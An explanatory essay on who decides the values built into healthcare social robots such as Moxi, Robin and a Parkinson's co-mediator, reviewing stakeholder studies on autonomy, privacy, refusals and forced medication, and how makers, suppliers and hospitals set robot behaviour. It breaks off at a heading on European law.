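# Who decides the values built into a healthcare robot, and how to make those decisions inclusive, non-discriminatory and fair

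## What does it mean to build values into a healthcare robot?

A social robot is a physical machine, at least partly autonomous, that interacts with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. Hospitals, clinics and care homes use social robots to fetch supplies, keep patients company, remind them to take medicine and link them with remote clinicians. Researchers call a robot socially assistive when it helps mainly through interaction, by encouraging, reminding or guiding people. Because social robots work among people who are ill, frightened or dependent on others, deciding whom a robot visits first, how close it rolls to a bed and what it tells a child about a needle involves deciding what matters. The people who make these decisions often don't regard them as decisions about values.

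### Robots in use in 2026

Moxi, a wheeled robot from Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, moves supplies and medications in more than 25 US hospitals so that nurses can stay on the ward, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Patients meet it too. CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* describes a Moxi at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles that stopped at a patient's room to collect lab samples and drop off toiletries, flashed a heart in its pixelated eyes and rolled away to the lift. One patient there asked if it could come back and say hello after her surgery.

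Robin, a robot made by Expper Technologies of Glendale, California, has no arms and works by talking. Around 30 hospitals, dental clinics and adult care facilities use it (Wessling, 2026, *How Robin, the robotic companion, keeps patients calm during hospital visits*). It plays with children who are waiting for a procedure and tells them what to expect. In nursing homes, it plays memory games with people who have dementia and leads breathing exercises (Golden, 2025, *Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot*). Robin was then about 30% autonomous, and remote operators controlled the rest. By August 2026, Expper's co-founder Davit Martirosyan was saying that AI could handle most situations, with operators handling the others.

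Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital that can stand in for a doctor working remotely, bring a patient water or guide them to treatment. Euronews' *Cuando el cuidador es un robot* (2026) describes Emma and Willi, robots that talk with older people in German care homes and remind them to take their medicine.

### Values, stakeholders and fairness

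A value is something a person or group considers important in life, such as privacy, safety or autonomy. For example, a care-home resident who would rather take a pill late than have a robot announce it across the dining room is putting privacy ahead of punctual treatment. A built-in value is one that a robot's design, rules, training or default settings tend to promote, whether or not anyone intended it. A robot that gives reminders at full volume wherever the resident is promotes punctual treatment over privacy, even if its engineers only wanted the reminders to be audible. The resident faces a value conflict, in which serving one value means giving up some of another.

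The stakeholders are everyone who uses the robot or is affected by it, including the neighbour at the table who overhears the reminder and the visitor who steps aside for Moxi in a corridor. A clinical encounter is a meeting between a patient and those who treat or care for them, such as a bedside visit where Alter-Ego takes the absent doctor's place. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or care home that buys the robot and decides how to use it.

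Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. A ward would discriminate directly if it told its robot to skip disabled patients because their visits take longer. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone in a way that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. A robot that communicates only by sound is a plausible example, because every patient gets the same interface but some cannot use it. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 248 publications on the care of older people, includes the concern that such robots shut out people with hearing or speech impairments.

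Fairness divides in a similar way. Distributive fairness concerns who gets what, such as how a children's ward shares out Robin's afternoon. Procedural fairness concerns how the ward made that decision, including whether parents and nurses had a say and whether anyone could object. One can exist without the other. A manager acting alone might divide the time evenly, while a well-run meeting might still give most of it to the most cheerful children.

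### Where the values come in

The earliest choice is what the robot is for. Karen Khachikyan, Expper's chief executive, told Golden that a lonely childhood made him want to build a robot that could be a person's friend. His developers tried it in several industries before an investor suggested children's hospitals. Diligent instead chose the errands that take nurses away from patients. Such choices reflect a view of which work humans should keep doing, and views differ. David Marshall, the chief nursing executive at Cedars-Sinai, told CBS News that "robots touch things and people touch people." Expper, by contrast, eventually plans for Robin to help elderly patients change their clothes and go to the bathroom.

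Developers also choose a robot's appearance and voice. Robin speaks in the high-pitched voice of a seven-year-old girl, and Expper has given it a backstory in which it came to Earth from the universe and hopes to befriend everyone. This character makes Robin a playmate for a child in hospital and something closer to a grandchild for a nursing home resident. Its use in nursing homes raises a concern, found in the literature Leineweber and colleagues reviewed, that childlike designs may infantilise or stigmatise the people who use them.

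Developers also build values into the rules and scripts they write. Robin stops moving if it loses its connection entirely, which puts safety ahead of finishing the visit. It also tells children about its own experience of the procedure they are about to have. At UMass Memorial Children's Medical Center, a specialist showed a six-year-old with leukaemia an intravenous line while Robin played a cartoon of itself getting one. The script may well calm a child, but it puts comfort ahead of literal truth, because a robot can't have an intravenous line.

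Scripts cover only what their writers foresee. Many recent robots converse through a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, so nobody writes each reply. The robot's values come from that text, which can carry prejudices, and from the answers that developers rewarded in training. Learning also continues after the sale. Diligent feeds its fleet's experience back into the model that steers Moxi, so the model learns from the hospitals that can afford a Moxi. Expper adjusted Robin's personality by watching how people responded. When asked for its favourite animal, Robin first answered "dog", then "cat", then "chicken", and Expper kept "chicken" because it made the children laugh. Khachikyan concludes that "Robin was designed by users." This overstates the users' role, because Expper could learn from the children's laughter which answer was funniest, but not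 whether parents mind a machine that stores their child's name and favourite songs.

A robot's default priorities are harder to see. Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, said that the first Moxi "often had to move conservatively" in crowded hallways, whereas Moxi 2.0 moves more confidently and just as safely. Faster perception can ease the trade-off between caution and speed, and Diligent says Moxi 2.0's perception is 10 to 15 times faster. Engineers must still choose how fast the robot moves and how far it stays from a patient using a walking frame, and a robot can make people feel crowded without touching them.

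Finally, the deployer's instructions build in values. In a corridor at HealthBridge Children's Hospital in California, a staff member read out a list of patients for Robin to visit and the minutes to spend with each, which determined how Robin's time was shared among them. Remote operators add their own judgements. Martirosyan told Wessling that Robin does not guide or push children to do things. He also recalled a boy who had refused food for two days. After some play, Robin said that it had to charge its battery and that the boy needed to charge himself by eating. That remark pushed the boy to eat and placed his health above his refusal, although most people would call it kind.

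### Intended, embodied and realised values

Values can enter a robot in many ways, so the values designers have in mind may differ from those patients encounter. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes between intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are those the designers aim for. A design embodies a value only if the designers made it for that value and proper use promotes the value because of how they made it. Realised values are those that come about in practice. The makers of a badly designed pacemaker, for example, intended it to promote the patient's well-being, but the device does not embody that value.

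Moxi illustrates the other gap. Diligent intends the robot to free nurses for patient care. Children's Hospital Los Angeles told The Robot Report that its Moxis had made more than 40,000 deliveries and saved staff over 16,000 hours, or roughly 24 minutes a delivery. On those figures, the design does embody the value of saving staff time. The value realised in practice depends on how the hospital uses those hours. Casey Wilbert, a vice president of Rochester Regional Health in New York, which runs eight of the robots, listed among their attractions that "you're not paying overtime" and that they take no sick days. A hospital that used the saved hours to cut its payroll would realise thrift instead of the patient care Diligent intended, without any change to the robot's code.

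The distinction shows who has to act. If the design matches the intention but the results disappoint, the deployer can change how it uses the robot. If the design itself falls short, the maker has to alter it. If unforeseen harm appears, such as discrimination, the designers may have to add a value they had not aimed for. Robots that learn can also adapt away from a value they embodied at the start, which a hospital would miss if it checked a robot only on the day of purchase.

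Van de Poel's term "embodied value" is narrower than "built-in value". Suppose a speech-only robot excludes deaf patients, though nobody intended it to. On his account, the robot fails to embody inclusion but does not embody exclusion, and its designers have a duty to redesign it once the exclusion is clear. Under the broader term, the exclusion is built in from the first day. Deaf patients are excluded either way, but the difference matters a lot when judging the designers.

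### Is a robot just a neutral tool?

Some people reject the idea that objects can contain values. A knife can peel an orange or kill someone, they argue, and the good or evil lies in what the user does with it. The most developed defence of this view comes from the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. As Miller reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt says that if objects contain values in any sense worth discussing, we should be able to find those values by examining the objects, but we cannot. The blueprint of a bridge shows heights and materials, but nobody can point to a value on it. Pitt concludes that objects contain either no values or values only in a trivial sense. He adds that people see different values in the same football stadium, and asks whose values it is then supposed to hold.

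The argument would be that Robin's blueprint shows wheels, a screen and a loudspeaker, but no comfort or condescension, because those exist only in the people who meet the robot. The Rochester example gives this some support, since the same Moxi can serve quite different ends.

Miller answers that an object can embody a value even if nobody spots it. High bars that divide a city bench into seats keep homeless people from lying down, and they work better because most passers-by never notice this. Designers and historians can often identify such values, and Miller offers a test for them. An object embodies a value if its function is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Moxi's wheels fail the test, because anything that delivers supplies needs to move. Robin's voice comes much closer to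 passing, because a loudspeaker could produce any voice, and Robin has a little girl's to make the machine a friend. (A voice is partly software, but Miller denies that content separates cleanly from the hardware that carries it.) Values in objects also last, so a choice that a few people made in a Los Angeles apartment can keep shaping encounters in dozens of buildings they never visit.

Pitt's position is still somewhat useful as a warning, because a hospital should not be able to blame a robot for how the hospital uses it. But it describes robots poorly. A knife does nothing until someone picks it up, whereas a robot sets its own pace and produces its own words according to settings that the patient did not choose. Often the patient is not using the robot and is simply in bed when it comes in.

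### A robot between patient and carer

A proposed robot for people with Parkinson's disease shows how much such a machine could change a clinical encounter. The disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, which clinicians call facial masking. People with facial masking can report their feelings accurately, but listeners tend to discount what they say because their expressions do not match their words. A slack mouth and an unbroken stare come across as coldness, apathy or incompetence, and even a sincere smile can look false if the muscles around the eyes stay still. Clinicians make the same mistake. A clinician who expects little of a patient may conduct the interview differently, and the patient may then withdraw, which seems to confirm the first impression.

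*Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots* (Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, 2014) proposed breaking this pattern with a robot "co-mediator" that would express through posture and distance what the patient's face cannot. Ronald Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology; Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen work at Tufts University, in computer science and occupational therapy respectively. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin planned to start with a small humanoid and to estimate feelings from heart rate, blood pressure, skin response and speech, with a hand paddle for signalling directly. The software would track the patient's shame and embarrassment and the carer's empathy, and the robot would act when shame rose too high or empathy fell too low. Arkin wanted each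 person to have a true picture of what the other was going through, rather than to have the robot "fix" the relationship.

Two components that Arkin's laboratory first built for military robots keep the machine within bounds. An "ethical governor" blocks or changes impermissible actions. An "ethical adaptor" adjusts behaviour through artificial emotions, originally guilt and now also empathy. It calculates how much empathy a situation calls for with a short formula:

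Empathy = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the situation's power to arouse empathy, θ is the robot's threshold, and a, between 0 and 1, reflects how necessary an empathic response is. With invented values of 6 for β, 2 for θ and 0.5 for a, the result is 2. Raising the threshold to 5 lowers the result to 0.5, even though the patient is just as distressed. Whoever set the higher threshold has decided that this distress deserves less of a response.

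Pettinati and Arkin (2018), in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, worked out when the robot should step in. Software turns sensor readings into cues, such as an averted gaze, a raised voice or very few words. From the cues it marks each of several relationship problems as present or absent, and each problem has its own remedy:

- If the carer is inattentive or aggressive, the robot encourages empathy.
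- If the patient is withdrawn or hostile, it tries to lift the patient's mood.
- If someone's signals are missing or contradict each other, it prompts that person to reflect.
- If one person does not respond to what the other feels, it tries to reduce the mismatch.

When several problems occur at once, the software selects the most important one, then picks one version of the remedy by a weighted random draw. The robot is meant to leave the two people alone unless the patient's dignity is under threat.

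If a doctor looks at a screen while a patient describes a bad week in a flat voice, the robot could detect the averted gaze and draw the doctor's attention back. This helps the patient, but it also means the robot is assessing the doctor's bedside manner and may display feelings the patient meant to hide. Arkin and colleagues also suggested that the robot could tell the clinician what it had learned about the patient during relaxed conversation at home. Their account of dignity includes privacy, autonomy, self-respect and freedom from strong or continued pain, so the robot could protect one part of a patient's dignity by giving up another.

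There is much stronger evidence that people misread masked faces than that a robot can correct those misreadings. In 2018 Pettinati and Arkin were still setting up the study meant to validate their model. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) found that most work on robots that enhance patients' social behaviour consisted of observational case studies or conceptual proposals.

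The researchers chose dignity as the value this robot serves. They drew on writing about dignity in the care of the elderly, and the US National Science Foundation paid for the five-year project. They also took the list of relationship problems from a school of human mediation and decided which should come first. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, set out to protect the dignity of both patient and carer, whereas the 2018 model steps in only for the patient. That model would treat an exhausted husband who raised his voice as a source of the problem.

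In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim, Arkin and Pettinati (2017) consulted older people after deciding what the robot's behaviour was meant to achieve. They showed people aged 60 or over videos of simulated interventions, asked whether the robot had responded appropriately, and used the answers to look for ways to improve its rules.

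## Which values have been proposed, and do the people affected agree on them?

Arkin's group chose dignity, but other researchers have proposed longer lists of values for care robots, drawn mostly from philosophy, earlier papers and official guidelines. Patients, relatives and staff recognise nearly all of these values when researchers do ask them. They disagree about how to act on the values in practice, and about which should take priority when a resident refuses her medicine or wants a camera switched off.

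### Where the lists come from

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe started by asking what good care is. Her framework builds on value sensitive design, a method for identifying stakeholders' values and working them into a technology throughout its design. Critics say it gives designers no way to distinguish moral values from preferences, so a designer who has collected everyone's wishes still cannot justify putting one above another. Van Wynsberghe therefore took her values from care ethics, which locates morality in the relationship between people who need care and people who give it.

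*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* sets out the four values that van Wynsberghe adapted from the care ethicist Joan Tronto. Attentiveness is the carer's ability to recognise what someone needs, responsibility is the concern to meet that need, and competence is the ability to meet it. Reciprocity is the patient's ability to guide the carer in return. A designer describes a care practice as people perform it now, then as it would be with a robot, and compares how well each version meets the four values. A robot that took over the evening medicine round might competently deliver every pill on time but miss that a patient had been crying, which an attentive nurse would have noticed. One objection in the paper is that the four values displace others that may matter in care. Van Wynsberghe's later work with Filippo Santoni de Sio accommodated some of these, including individual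 autonomy.

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper of the University of Warwick started from a particular machine. A European project called ACCOMPANY was developing a robot companion for older people who live alone and can make their own decisions, but whose health and memory are starting to decline. From the philosophical literature and the robot's intended purposes they drew six values, which Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, define roughly as follows:

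- Autonomy is being able to make choices and lead one's life as one chooses.
- Independence is being able to act on those choices without significant help from others.
- Enablement is gaining or regaining the abilities that daily life requires.
- Safety is protection from sources of harm.
- Privacy is restricted access to information about oneself, including what others could learn by watching.
- Social connectedness is regular contact with other people.

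Autonomy and independence can conflict. A woman who has the robot fetch all her drinks is exercising her autonomy, but she may lose the ability to fetch them herself. Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy should take priority in such conflicts, consistent with the aim of letting older people keep as much autonomy as younger people have.

Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel proposed a broader scheme with three tiers of values. Under this scheme, designers should promote the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and respect four values from the European Commission's expert group on AI: autonomy, avoiding harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability roughly means that people can find out how a system works and who answers for it. The third tier holds values specific to the setting. The scheme's breadth fills a gap in van Wynsberghe's framework, which focuses on good relations between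 one carer and one patient. Britain's National Health Service, for example, has supplied health information through Amazon's Alexa, and van Wynsberghe's framework covers little of Amazon's role. However, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, note that the setting-specific values play a subordinate role in the scheme, and that Umbrello and van de Poel used conceptual analysis to work out those values for a hospital robot.

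*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews the values that researchers have discussed for social robots in healthcare, education and homes. The team searched four databases and kept 43 papers from more than 2,000 records. They coded 235 passages, grouped the topics under nine values and asked six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology to revise the result. The revised list became the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass, a web tool with 26 topics under eight values: agency, autonomy, connectedness, dignity, equity, privacy, virtue and welfare. Designers can use it to consider, for example, whether a companion robot will help its owner meet people or replace human company. The list draws on a narrow group of people, since all 43 papers came from researchers in North America and Western Europe and the experts consulted included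 no patients or care staff.

### How much weight a refusal carries

Draper and Sorell wanted to know whether people who had never seen their framework would share its priorities. With partners in France, the Netherlands and the UK, Draper and Sorell held 21 focus groups with 123 older people, family carers and paid carers. The groups discussed four stories about people who live with a Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm:

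- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and should move about more. She ignores the robot's prompts and tells her nurse that she is doing as advised.
- Frank, 89, has one friend left to talk to about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends.
- Nina, 70, has become rude since her stroke. Her robot withholds help until she says please.
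- Louis, 75, plays online poker through the robot and refuses to let it tell his daughters-in-law when he falls. He once lay on the floor for hours and developed an infection.

Participants first tried to resolve the conflict. Older people tended to suggest a compromise, such as Frank giving the forum a try, while family carers relied on persuasion. Paid carers preferred to negotiate and conceded less. One paid carer in England would have told Louis to accept the alerts or lose support at home. If none of this worked, the groups generally thought the older person's wishes should prevail, except when Louis fell. The predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should then call for help even if he didn't want it to. They would let him choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited, but would not let him turn the alarm off.

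Draper and Sorell admit that their scenarios "will almost certainly have biased the results". They built each scenario around values already on their list, so finding no new values is weak evidence that the list is complete. The exception participants made for serious falls is more informative, because it went against the ranking the researchers favoured.

Zhong and Schmiedel found a similar pattern in a nursing home, where they studied plans for a robot that would escort residents to therapy. Its six tasks would be receiving the assignment, finding the resident, giving a reminder, guiding the resident to the therapy room, keeping in contact on the way and handing over to the therapist. The 23 participants were five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Interviewers first asked open questions about each task, then laid out cards naming 14 values and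 asked participants to pick the three that mattered most for that task. The researchers also ran two focus groups and showed residents a real robot in one of them.

Every group agreed that a resident may refuse therapy. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try motivating people before accepting a refusal. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and doubted that a robot could tell when another two sentences would help and when they would be pointless. Staff also wanted the robot to report refusals so that they could step in. Zhong and Schmiedel present this as a compromise between care and autonomy, but it may not feel like one to a resident who has to refuse a nurse after already refusing the robot.

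Safety was harder to settle. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, one because they didn't want to burden the robot. A carer objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and that staff might not find them afterwards, so in this case "safety comes first". Zhong and Schmiedel encourage designers to look for ways to keep residents safe without making them feel powerless.

Forcing medicine on someone is a more extreme case. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues interviewed 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. An anthropologist read them a story in which a robot nurse follows a doctor's orders to medicate an unwilling patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and the loss of autonomy troubled many so much that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because a human would know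 what they were doing, while others pointed out that you can ask a human for reasons. A few residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly and supposed they would get used to anything. This sounds more like resignation than agreement, but the two could easily look the same in a questionnaire.

Laakasuo and colleagues then ran four experiments with other adults. In their story, set in 2035, a patient refuses medicine that would help but is not strictly necessary. A human or robot nurse either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor and respects the refusal. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a public library, participants rated forced medication by a robot about one point lower on a seven-point scale than the same act by a human. They rated the two nurses about equally when the nurse respected the refusal. The pattern held in the other three experiments, with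 267, 500 and 981 people, which varied the nurse's competence, whether the patient later died and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI. The difference explained only a few per cent of the variation in ratings.

People seem to judge verbal insistence differently from force. When 524 adults, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, read about a human or robot nurse who only told a patient she would have to take her medicine, they found the human's and the robot's conduct about equally acceptable. They approved more of a nurse who accepted the refusal (5.16 against 4.54 on a seven-point scale) and thought that nurse much warmer, but they rated the insistent nurse slightly more competent and trustworthy. A hospital that adjusted its robot to score well on trust could therefore make it more insistent than people think is right. All these ratings concern imaginary patients, and real patients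 who refuse medicine may feel more strongly.

### Who may watch, and who may be told

Disagreements about privacy are different, because the people who want information about a patient are often those who provide the care. Participants in Draper and Sorell's groups mostly accepted that clinicians could see health data from the robot, but they did not want it to go to relatives. One Dutch carer liked that patients could no longer cheat when reporting their measurements. Others feared that the robot would watch the carers too. Draper and Sorell reject using a robot to check whether patients are telling the truth. They argue that a patient with a robot should be as free to fib to the nurse about her exercises as a patient without one.

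Participants in Zhong and Schmiedel's nursing home study wanted the robot to chat about things that interested the resident. Residents seemed willing to let it know about their hobbies and former jobs, but all the relatives disliked the idea of giving it information about the family. A bystander suggested that the robot should learn about residents only by talking to them, so that it wouldn't startle people by knowing things they had never told it.

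Residents and carers also had different ideas of confidentiality. One resident expected that anything he told the robot would stay between them. Carers generally agreed but made an exception for information about a resident's physical and psychological condition, and carers and therapists wanted the robot to carry reports between the ward and the therapy room. That exception could cover most of what an ill or lonely person would confide. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff were watching them through the robot.

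Staff do not all agree with one another, either. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, asked 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical workers about a man who has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so that a care robot can monitor him, but he doesn't want it to watch him undress. Medical staff tended to agree that the robot should stop filming at once if he told it to (an average score of 5.28), while care workers averaged 3.82. If these answers used the same seven-point scale as the study's satisfaction ratings, the care workers were close to neutral. They were more inclined than medical staff to see filming as a necessary part of care (5.23 against 3.96). Yet both groups agreed that older people or their families should be able to change the robot's settings, which fits poorly with the care workers'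 doubts about letting the man stop the camera.

When a man ignores the robot's reminders to take a lunchtime pill because the pill makes him sleepy, both groups thought the robot should not give up at his first refusal. Many participants thought it should offer the pill at least three times, then record the refusal and notify medical staff or his guardian.

Kim and colleagues based the ethical settings of their teddy-bear-like robot, Dori, on the care workers' judgments, because Dori would take over some of the workers' tasks. Dori stops after three prompts and sends a record to the family and medical staff. To reduce the privacy problem, the software extracts only the positions of the person's joints from the camera images, which should prevent anyone from later seeing a picture of the man undressed. But the robot still monitors him while he undresses, which is what he objected to. No older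 people took part in the interviews, and the researchers assumed that older people's goals would be the same as their families'.

The wider literature is also divided on privacy. A review by Leineweber and colleagues, based on a search in early 2023, lists it as both a hazard and an opportunity. A robot that collects and transmits health data intrudes on the person it helps. But it can also restore some privacy, because human carers inevitably see intimate parts of a person's life, while a robot has no personal interest in them. The review found both hazards and opportunities for most of the other values too. Robots might keep isolated people company or reduce their contact with humans, and they might help people live independently or make them dependent on a machine. Leineweber and colleagues add that much of this debate still rests on hopes and fears, with little evidence of how robots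 affect people's quality of life.

### Values that the lists overlooked

Participants in the nursing-home study chose each of the 14 values on the cards at least once, and Zhong and Schmiedel identified eight more in their answers to the open questions. One of these, individuality, meaning attention to each person's needs and preferences, was the second most mentioned value, after competence and ahead of trust and safety.

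Participants added only two of the eight values, humour and mindfulness, and the researchers inferred the other six from the transcripts. The ranking therefore partly reflects how the researchers read the interviews, and it covers only one robot in one home. How often people mention a value is also a poor guide to its importance. Autonomy ranked low, probably because it arose mainly when residents refused therapy, yet everyone agreed that these refusals should be respected.

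Every group in this home raised calmness, which was on one of the cards but which researchers seldom treat as a core value in care or in robot design. Residents wanted the robot to check whether they were in the mood to talk, to approach without startling them, and to signal and pass on the left when it overtook them in a corridor. A carer said the robot should respond slowly and do one thing at a time, because a frantic machine would overwhelm people. A manager who judged the robot by how many residents it delivered on time would instead encourage faster behaviour.

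Collaboration was not one of the values on the cards, and it mattered mostly to staff. They wanted the robot to report whether it had found a resident and to alert them if someone seemed unwell. They also expected to help the robot, for example by getting a resident dressed when it could not. Once a robot takes over reminding and fetching people, staff need to know which jobs are still theirs, or a resident may be left half-dressed because everyone assumes someone else will help.

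Privacy also involved more than data protection. One resident was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another insisted that it ask permission first. A third did not want to deal with the robot every day. A single setting for entering rooms would suit only some of them.

### Why agreement on a list settles little

In *More Process, Less Principles*, the philosophers Amitabha Palmer and David Schwan (2023) give three reasons why people who all accept a list of principles can still disagree so much: its terms are ambiguous, it doesn't rank values that conflict, and it leaves out values with no sign that they are missing. They add that a list made specifically for medicine can have the same faults.

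People can agree on an ambiguous word while meaning different things by it. Palmer and Schwan give the example of the US Department of Defense, whose AI principles include being "equitable". The department explains that it does not mean fairness in the usual sense, because it wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. People at the nursing home also understood the same words differently, though the differences were less extreme. Residents associated respect with letting them make their own decisions, but two relatives thought that a respectful robot should also show some authority, or residents might not follow it. Fairness meant decent manners in one conversation, such as using formal address, and in another it meant that the robot should go and help someone else during a therapy session instead of waiting outside.

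Experts also define the same value in different ways. The Compass first defined fairness as treating everyone equally, but after an expert review Abbo and colleagues changed this to treating everyone fairly according to their needs. A children's ward that gave each patient ten minutes with Robin would meet the first definition, but it could fail the second if one child was terrified and the others were only bored. Autonomy in the Compass covers emotional attachment to the robot and manipulation by it, while Sorell and Draper use the word to mean running one's own life. A team that promised to "protect autonomy" could therefore meet one definition and ignore the other.

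The ranking problem arises whenever two values on a list conflict. The European expert group, for example, doesn't rank its principles. According to Palmer and Schwan, someone who puts autonomy above a patient's welfare in one case and below it in another needs a reason for the difference, and the list doesn't provide one.

Sorell and Draper do rank their values, putting autonomy first except where there is serious danger. This is an advantage, but it doesn't settle how long the robot should wait before raising an alarm. Their participants wanted the robot to override Louis only when he would otherwise come to harm, and they disagreed about when that point arrives. One Dutch carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Louis falls about once a week and usually gets up with the robot's help. If that took him 15 minutes, the ten-minute rule would alert his relatives every week,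 which he wanted to avoid. A one-hour rule would prevent those alarms, but he could lie injured for most of that hour.

Leineweber and colleagues collected 13 unsettled questions, including whose interests should come first, who should decide for people with cognitive impairments, and when a robot may act without consent to protect someone. They used five general principles to find the ethical issues in the literature: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, justice and explicability. These principles helped them find the questions, but answering the questions requires a view about which values matter more.

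Finally, a list draws attention away from the values it omits. Palmer and Schwan observe that none of the general sets of AI principles they examined included caring, although it would be a mistake to ignore caring when deciding whether to put robots in a nursing home. They suggest that this happens because academics and policymakers write most lists far from the places that will use them. A missing value is most likely to be neglected when it conflicts with one on the list. Van Wynsberghe's four values put care at the centre but don't include privacy. Individuality came second in Zhong and Schmiedel's study but had no card, so it would have been missed if they had only asked people to choose cards.

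### What lists are still good for

Defenders of lists can reply that a list states only minimum conditions and was never meant to settle every case. Palmer and Schwan accept much of this. They say that lists keep broad values in view, help to identify stakeholders and give decision-makers an accessible starting point. Their own proposal keeps principles and adds a decision procedure. But they also cite evidence that ethical guidelines have not changed how professionals develop these technologies.

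Asking people about specific values can bring out concerns they would not otherwise have raised. A resident in Zhong and Schmiedel's study pointed to the card marked "trust" and explained that the robot must keep his confidences. The card defined trust as a firm belief that someone or something is reliable, and did not mention confidentiality. In Kim and colleagues' study, the two groups were equally satisfied with the services the robot would offer, and their disagreement about the camera emerged only when the researchers asked about dignity, control and privacy.

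The case for minimum conditions is strongest when they describe a situation and not just a value, because "respect autonomy" alone rules out very little. The studies support more specific requirements: a robot should not force medicine on a patient who refuses it, should accept a resident's final refusal of therapy, and should call for help when someone has fallen and cannot get up. Most people in these studies would accept all three, and a hospital could test a robot against them before buying it. These requirements would not, however, prevent a robot from rushing residents down the corridor or asking loudly about their families.

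Beyond the minimum, someone has to decide how many minutes the robot waits, how many times it asks and who hears about a refusal. Kim and colleagues gave the care workers' judgments priority. If they had followed the medical staff's judgments instead, the man in the bathroom would have had a stronger claim to having the camera turned off as soon as he asked.

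## Who sets the values now, and what does the law require?

The researchers who built the care robot Dori controlled the whole machine, so they could choose whose judgments to follow. A hospital that buys a commercial robot has much less freedom, because the manufacturer and its suppliers and owners have decided most of the robot's behavior before hospital staff first see it. The law limits some of those decisions, mainly those involving injury, personal data and discrimination. It provides far less guidance on courtesy, persistence or whose turn comes first.

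### From the laboratory to the bedside

Even the maker does not control every part of the robot. Diligent Robotics put the first Moxi on a wheeled base from another company, Fetch Robotics. Zebra Technologies bought Fetch in 2021 and was winding the business down by December 2025, according to The Robot Report. Skild AI then bought Zebra's robotics division in April 2026. These changes left Diligent and other customers facing uncertainty, and Diligent designed Moxi 2.0 so that it could change bases later. A base affects how tightly a robot turns and how quickly it stops, so its supplier can limit how the robot moves around a patient's bed.

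Robots that converse often rely on a language model trained by another company. That company decides what the model will refuse to discuss, how it responds to someone who mentions suicide, and how far its customers can change either. OpenAI's published Model Spec, for example, puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user, who on a ward is usually the patient. A robot maker can instruct such a model to be cheerful but cannot lift a restriction that OpenAI has fixed, and the patient can change only what both companies have left open.

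The robot's maker settles more of these choices than anyone else. Expper gave its robot Robin a little girl's voice and a backstory, so a hospital that wants Robin for other reasons still gets a character designed to be a child's friend. Takanori Shibata, the Japanese engineer who created the therapeutic robot Paro, modelled it on a baby harp seal. He had found that people compared robotic cats and dogs unfavourably with real ones, whereas few people have ever held a seal. A nursing home can decide whether to buy Paro, but it can't ask for one that looks less like a baby animal.

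Makers listen to customers. Diligent redesigned Moxi's handles after comments from the nurses and pharmacy teams who load and unload the robot. But a patient who finds Moxi intrusive may never speak to anyone at Diligent.

Investors and owners decide which robots stay in use. Serve Robotics, which develops pavement delivery robots, bought Diligent for $29 million in January 2026. Diligent says that shared research spending has since sped up its work. Embodied, a Californian company, sold a talking companion robot for children called Moxie, which is unrelated to Moxi and relied on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that a funding round had collapsed and that the robots would stop working, which no setting on the robot could have prevented. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and later offered software that could keep some of the robots running.

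The hospital then chooses among finished products. According to Palmer and Schwan, the process often begins when doctors or administrators hear about a new technology. The purchase must satisfy the committees responsible for procurement, safety, quality and data security, and often requires a pilot study. Palmer and Schwan argue that developers design many products mainly around savings, efficiency and safety because institutions are the buyers. A committee can reject a robot that leaks data or hits people, but it is less clear which committee would reject one that talks to older patients as if they were children.

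Staff have more control over daily use. At HealthBridge, a staff member told Robin whom to visit and for how long, which matters a great deal to the children, including those left off the list. The patient has the least control. She can ignore the robot or tell it to leave, but whether it goes depends on the maker's programming or a remote operator's decision.

### When European law treats a robot as high-risk

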